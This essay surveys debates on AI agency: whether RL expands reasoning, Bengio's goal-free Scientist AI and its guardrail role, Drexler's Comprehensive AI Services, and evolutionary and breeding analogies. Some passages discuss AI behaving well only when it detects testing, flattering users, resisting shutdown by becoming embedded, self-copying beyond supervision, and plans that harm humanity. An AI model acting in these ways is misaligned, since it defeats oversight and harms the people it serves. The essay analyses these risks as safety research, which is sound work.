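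Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, replied that the decline over many tries hides real gains. Their model made eight attempts at each training problem. If even one attempt succeeds, the model would almost certainly solve that problem within 256 tries anyway, so further practice on it can't expand the set of problems the model can solve. It only makes the model favour a few familiar solutions over others that it may need for other problems. They found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary RL, though the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

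They then concentrated training on problems with few or no successes. With 256 tries per problem, the new method solved 63.3% of the problems in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, against 53.3% for the base model and 46.7% for a standard RL method. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gain over the base model is three problems. On three larger tests, the new method improved on the base model by at most 0.4 percentage points. Chen and colleagues have shown that RL need not reduce the range of problems a model can solve, but their evidence that RL extends that range is weak.

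Their remedy is a way of choosing what to train on, though a fixed formula makes the choice rather than the model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) starts from the same difficulty. If a model never solves a problem, there is no successful solution to reinforce, yet these are the problems it could learn most from. One possible remedy is a curriculum, in which easier problems prepare the model for harder ones.

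RL may also build new abilities out of old ones, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues. Suppose a problem takes 10 steps and a model gets each step right 30% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about six times in a million, so 256 tries will almost never be enough. If RL raises each step to 90%, the model solves the problem 35% of the time. It can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach, without having learned any new step.

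This may be why both sides can cite good experiments. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that RL mostly sharpens abilities where the base model already succeeds, and may unlock new ones near the edge of what it can do. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) also reports evidence that models learn to combine skills from earlier training, but says it is unclear how far they can learn completely new ones. Yue and colleagues tested models of at most 32 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues tested one of 7 billion, so neither result is much evidence about the far larger RL runs at the leading companies.

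Access to software tools provides a simpler case for sense 2. A model can find yesterday's football results with one search, which no amount of RL could teach it. It can also test a program it has just written by running it. A person could run the searches and programs for the model, so doing this alone mostly makes the model faster. But few people would have the patience to help with a task that needs hundreds of searches, each depending on the last.

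### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to build a system that is intelligent but has no goals. He and a dozen co-authors proposed this system, which they called "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The paper argued that the companies' race to build general-purpose agents could end in misuse or an irreversible loss of human control. In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop Scientist AI. LawZero divides agency into the means to act, the pursuit of goals and intelligence. It aims to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

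Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design and a formal argument for its safety. The design centres on a predictor that estimates how probable a statement is, given the evidence. Before training, another program rewrites the data so that "someone claimed X" and "X is true" are different statements. The predictor then learns to explain a human threat or plea, whereas an ordinary language model would learn to continue it. This directly addresses the worry that models absorb agency from human text.

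The other main rule is that training must never reward the predictor for the effects of its predictions. The predictor can learn to forecast what would happen if it gave a certain answer, but its developers must not select the version whose answers led to results they liked. They must not even select the version that proved most accurate after release, because a predictor can improve its accuracy by making the world easier to predict. Anything it observes after release can be used only in a later training run.

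By Gwern's reasoning, these restrictions should make the predictor less intelligent, because it learns from a fixed dataset and can't run its own experiments. It does keep some agency in sense 2, since it can generate and weigh intermediate hypotheses, such as a sketch of a proof, before answering a hard question. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) promises that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, arguing that dishonesty would make a predictor of this design less accurate. This argument does not compare the predictor with an RL-trained agent that cost as much to build.

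The safety argument ends in a short formula:

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues group all the predictors that random starting settings could produce by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor that screens a chatbot's replies would have to misjudge 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

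That figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that the errors are independent. One false belief, such as that a certain kind of flattery is harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors together. Bengio and colleagues call the calculation illustrative, and their theorem does not assume independence. But they say that nobody can compute C or R directly in practice, and that tests can refute a claim that R is small but can't confirm it by themselves. The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or any agent that someone builds on top of the predictor.

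LawZero plans to use Scientist AI first as a guardrail on other companies' agents. The predictor would estimate how much a proposed action raises the risk of a specified harm compared with doing nothing, and separate code would block the action if the increase passed a threshold. The plan assumes that people will keep building agents, and uses a non-agent to check them.

So far the case for Scientist AI is theoretical. Bengio and colleagues specify what the program that separates claims from facts must achieve, but they have no finished algorithm for it. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Critics doubt it will catch up in time, because the leading models improve quickly and matching them is very expensive.

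## Drexler's AI services and the comparison with convergent evolution

Unlike Bengio, who wants to build AI that has no goals, Drexler accepts AI that has goals and acts on them, as long as each goal is limited. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), in which general AI capability comes from many services that each handle one kind of task, including some that build new services.

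### How services would add up to general AI

The AI researcher Rohin Shah, in his summary of Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, defined a service as an AI system that performs a particular task within limits on its time, resources and output. A translation program counts as a service, even if it uses extensive knowledge of physics and history, because it only translates the text it is given.

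Suppose a hospital wants new software to schedule its operating theatres. A development service would ask the staff what makes a good schedule, choose and train suitable components, test the result and hand over a scheduler. The scheduler doesn't improve itself, and the development service doesn't run the hospital. AI research is also a set of tasks, so services can take over more and more of it, and the technology then improves faster and faster without any program rewriting itself. Drexler says the "comprehensive" in Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) effectively means the same as the "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI).

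Drexler thinks that self-modifying AGI agents offer "no compelling value". He argues that loosely connected research services can improve AI, while some people expect such agents to emerge almost unavoidably once AI can improve AI. He also disputes the view that the agents would be irresistibly useful, because customers want a car driven or a theorem proved, and services can do both. Separate services are also easier to check, because engineers can test each one alone or use one to look for faults in another's proposals.

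Drexler still thinks people will probably build AGI agents "unless actively prevented", because so many dream of doing so and advanced services would make it easier. He also admits that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents.

### Where Drexler and Gwern disagree

Drexler accepts AI that acts. He counts self-driving cars as services, and he expects developers to use RL to train many other services. But he points out that the system that acts need not be the one that learns. The cars in a fleet send their records to the manufacturer, which trains new software for all of them. If 100,000 cars each drive for an hour, the manufacturer gains more than 11 years of driving experience. It gets the fresh data that Gwern considers a major advantage of agents, even though each car's goals end with its trip. The fleet also needs less human advice, since one answer about a strange junction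 can serve every car.

Drexler can therefore accept much of what Gwern argues about acting without approval (sense 1) and choosing what to compute and learn from (sense 2). The two disagree about whether these abilities will be combined in a unified system that pursues goals for years (sense 3). Drexler does not think CAIS rules out such a system. He imagines somebody giving an RL-driven system internet access and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. The system might bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid.

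When a reader of Shah's summary raised Gwern's argument as an objection to CAIS, Shah recalled it as the claim that agents can optimise things that tools can't, such as their own cognition. He replied that in CAIS, separate services improve cognition, so the whole system keeps getting better without being a classic AGI agent. This answer works well when the improvement happens between jobs, as it does for the cars, but less well for choices within a job, such as which file a coding agent should open next. A separate service could make those choices, but the agent would have to consult it at every step, so separating the two would make little difference.

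Shah nevertheless sided with Gwern overall, because he expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services.

### Whether integrated systems win

Shah based this expectation on the history of deep learning. In computer vision and language processing, engineers got much better results once they trained one network to do the whole job instead of connecting separate modules. He expected the same elsewhere. He thought systems of services would come first because they need less computing power, and that integrated systems would gradually replace them.

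Drexler replied that this history concerns single tasks. Ancient Greek and organic chemistry have few direct links, so he saw little to gain from learning them together. He also argued that a separate module can learn from more varied situations. For example, a system trained only on roads will rarely see a child chase a ball, which happens often on playgrounds. Shah agreed that modular systems would handle unfamiliar situations better, but expected integrated ones to do better on any particular task, given enough data and computing power.

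Richard Ngo (2019) argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He doubted that many complex tasks divide neatly. His example was writing the comments themselves, for which he relied on a changing overall impression of Drexler's ideas. He couldn't see how one service would hold that impression while another wrote the essay.

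Ngo also asked what would coordinate the services. An "overseer" service that assigns work to other services on a long project would need broad knowledge of the world and probably very long training episodes. It might then become the long-term agent that CAIS was supposed to make unnecessary. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services as well. The question would then be whether the divided version can compete.

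Limiting how long a service runs may not be enough to make it safe. In the discussion under Shah's summary, Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety, asked what would stop a bounded planning service from producing a plan to cure cancer that involved human extinction. Shah conceded that the dangerous subgoals could be in the plan rather than in the service, though he thought they would be easier to find and fix there. Whoever carries out the plan may keep going after the service has delivered it and stopped. As with Armstrong's tool AI, safety depends largely on whether a person reads the plan before it is carried out.

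### What language models changed

Drexler's report came out a month before OpenAI's first paper on the language model GPT-2. In 2023 a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that the report had missed the importance of foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. This spreads the cost of the general model across all those tasks. If automating one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, automating 100 tasks that way costs $100 trillion. But if a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, while all 100 cost about $1.1 trillion. Sharing a model also means that a fault in it can spread to every product based on it.

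Drexler acknowledged the same year that he had imagined specialised systems, whereas a single language model could provide many services. He wrote that this significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that unified systems would be more complex to build, and that general agents might be easier to achieve than he had thought. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unified agents were more valuable.

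The AI systems of 2026 fit parts of both predictions. Developers put most of their effort into a few general models, as Shah's view would suggest. People mostly use these models as Drexler described, for a huge number of bounded tasks. The same model might fix one person's program and translate another's contract, with no aim connecting the two jobs.

Agents also work in teams, where one might plan a job while others carry out or check parts of it. Drexler's *The Resource Frame* (2026) describes such compound systems, in which software starts dozens of models on demand for short tasks and no lasting entity is in charge. But team members are often copies of one model, so they may miss the same mistakes. The checks in CAIS work best when the services differ enough to catch each other's mistakes.

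Shah had treated integration and long-term goals as separate questions. So far, the leading models are highly integrated but usually work on a goal only until the user's task is done. Users largely set that limit, and they can assign longer tasks.

### The evolutionary claim

If customers and developers can choose how long an AI's goals last, the outcome depends on which systems they keep choosing. This resembles natural selection, and some writers expect AI to evolve certain traits as living things have. In convergent evolution, separate lineages that face similar problems independently arrive at a similar trait, as birds and bats did with wings. For AI, the claim would be as follows:

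1. AI systems differ in how far they act and pursue goals (variation).
2. New systems resemble the earlier ones that developers based them on (retention).
3. Markets and training favour goal-directed systems over others (selection).
4. Separate developers therefore arrive at goal-directed designs independently.

The first three steps apply the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI will meet these conditions. Many different systems exist, and some spread more than others. Traits can be retained without literal reproduction, because even developers who train a model from scratch reuse earlier designs and data.

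A modest advantage can have a large effect. Suppose 20% of AI products are agents, and developers copy an agent 1.5 times as often as a tool. After ten generations of products, about 94% would be agents. If developers copied agents 0.8 times as often, the share would fall to about 3%. Lewontin's conditions are met in both cases, so they don't determine whether agents become more or less common. Predicting that requires something like Gwern's argument that agents are worth more.

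Hendrycks goes further than Gwern and expects selection to make AI "selfish", meaning that AI systems will behave in ways that spread their own information at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. Suppose a company uses two systems, one easy to switch off and the other deeply embedded in its daily work. The company is more likely to keep the second, even if neither system aims to survive.

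Instrumental convergence, despite the similar name, is a different claim: that agents with very different final goals will seek similar means, such as resources and survival. It concerns what an agent could work out by reasoning, so it could be true of a single agent with no competitors. Natural selection needs a population but no reasoning. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes its host ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat them both, but the fluke has not planned this.

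Since instrumental convergence starts from an agent that already has goals, it can't explain why developers would build one. Drexler adds that it applies only to goals that extend far enough into the future. For example, continuing to run after translating a sentence doesn't help a program translate that sentence. Even a goal with a narrow subject needs limits on time and resources to be safe. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, observing that an AI trying to play the best possible game of chess could have reason to turn every available resource into chess-playing machinery.

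### How AI differs from organisms

Drexler thinks people expect AI to have lasting goals partly because every intelligent being they know evolved. His 2019 report compares evolved with engineered systems, and these are some of the differences:

| | Organisms | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new abilities | Gradual evolution | Research and development |
| Basis for learning | An individual's experience | Pooled training data |
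| Passing on knowledge | Teaching and imitation | Copying the model |
| Measure of success | Reproduction | Usefulness for a purpose |
| Continuous existence | Necessary | Optional |
| Acting on the world | Necessary | Optional |

The last row is the most important for Gwern's argument. An animal that never acts will starve, while a translation program can sit unused for a year and still work just as well. But optional features can still become nearly universal. Cars run without air conditioning, yet most new cars have it because buyers want it. Gwern argues AI agency will spread in the same way.

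In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler says that his opponents have to show that all sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerously autonomous, whereas he only has to show that some designs don't. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks intelligence always brings such autonomy. To answer Gwern, he also has to show that safer designs are good enough that people will choose them.

Drexler accepts that mind-like AI may be an attractor, a kind of design that development tends towards. He asks how large its "basin of attraction" is, meaning how many of the possible starting points lead there. Nobody knows, and finding out would require comparing many projects that began with very different methods, but nearly all of today's leading companies began with language models trained on human text.

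He also argues that optimisation makes systems more focused on their tasks. A racing car optimised for speed can't carry a busload of passengers, because every extra seat would slow it down. Similarly, an AI component optimised to do one job with few resources has none to spare for planning world domination. Foundation models have weakened this argument about abilities, since a model that writes excellent programs can usually discuss ancient Greek as well. The argument holds up better for goals. Training a model to finish a one-hour task doesn't reward it for pursuing outcomes a year away, though training it on a year-long task might.

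### Breeding as a better comparison

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks that AI development is more like domestication than evolution in the wild. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by keeping aggressive ones from reproducing, which is the opposite of selecting for selfishness. Domestication can still produce dangerous results, since some people breed dogs to fight, and armies may want AI that kills efficiently.

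On this view, AI will acquire the kinds of agency that its buyers want. A sheepdog has agency in senses 1 and 2 because it moves the flock without approval for each step and decides where to look, but it has no long-term plans for the farm. The comparison with breeding therefore supports much of what Gwern argues, but gives little reason to expect AI to develop long-term goals unless somebody selects for them.

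*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likens AI developers to natural selection because they reward the behaviour they want without knowing which internal structures produce it. Dog breeders didn't understand genes either, but they could watch a dog for years before breeding from it. Developers have much less time with each model, and a model might behave well only because it detects that they are testing it.

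Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI which hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is right about deliberate deception, but people can also select for a misleading appearance that the AI doesn't intend. If users prefer flattering answers, training on their ratings will produce an AI that flatters them. Drexler also worries that AI that evolves to please people could do catastrophic damage to their judgement.

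The comparison with breeding holds only while people control which systems get copied. If AI systems began to copy themselves and compete for computing power without supervision, they would have "gone feral", as Boudry and Friederich put it. Both agree with Hendrycks that this could be very dangerous.

### Whether AI companies are separate lineages

Convergence is significant only if the lineages are separate, as when bats and birds evolved wings independently. But AI companies read the same research, train their models on much of the same text and hire each other's staff. When one releases a successful coding agent, the others can study it and build their own. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection has less effect as companies share innovations across lineages in this way.

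Copying makes a shared trait much weaker evidence of a common pressure. Suppose a company with no particular reason to prefer agents has an even chance of building one anyway. If five such companies decide independently, all five will build agents only once in 32 cases. If the other four copy the first, all five will build agents half the time.

Some similarities may also come from a shared origin. Language models pick up goal-directed behaviour from human text, so several of them could share it because of that common source, just as cats and cows both have hair because they inherited it from a common ancestor. Largely unrelated fields provide better evidence of convergence. High-frequency traders and chess players removed people from decisions for their own reasons and with quite different software. Those cases support convergence towards acting without approval, but not towards long-term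 goals.

Selection can favour a trait wherever it came from, though. Bacteria often acquire antibiotic resistance genes from other bacteria, even other species, rather than evolving them separately, but the antibiotic still kills those without resistance. Similarly, a company might copy a rival's agent and keep it because customers prefer it. The objection about independence therefore weakens the evidence for the pressure Gwern describes, but does not show that the pressure is absent. It would be more informative to see which products companies keep after trying both tools and agents than to see which they copy.

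Strong selection need not favour planning. Plants make up most of the living matter on Earth and bacteria live almost everywhere, though neither plans. Eyes have evolved independently dozens of times, but planning years ahead as humans do apparently evolved only once. Ngo treats humans, the only example of general intelligence, as a reason to expect general AI to consist of agents with open-ended goals. But one example is weak evidence of how often selection produces such agents.

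But a rare trait can still matter a great deal. Boudry and Friederich note that humans and their livestock now account for more than 96% of the total weight of mammals, and the fate of many wild species depends on human decisions. Similarly, an economy could contain billions of translators and route planners while a few long-term agents made most of the important decisions.
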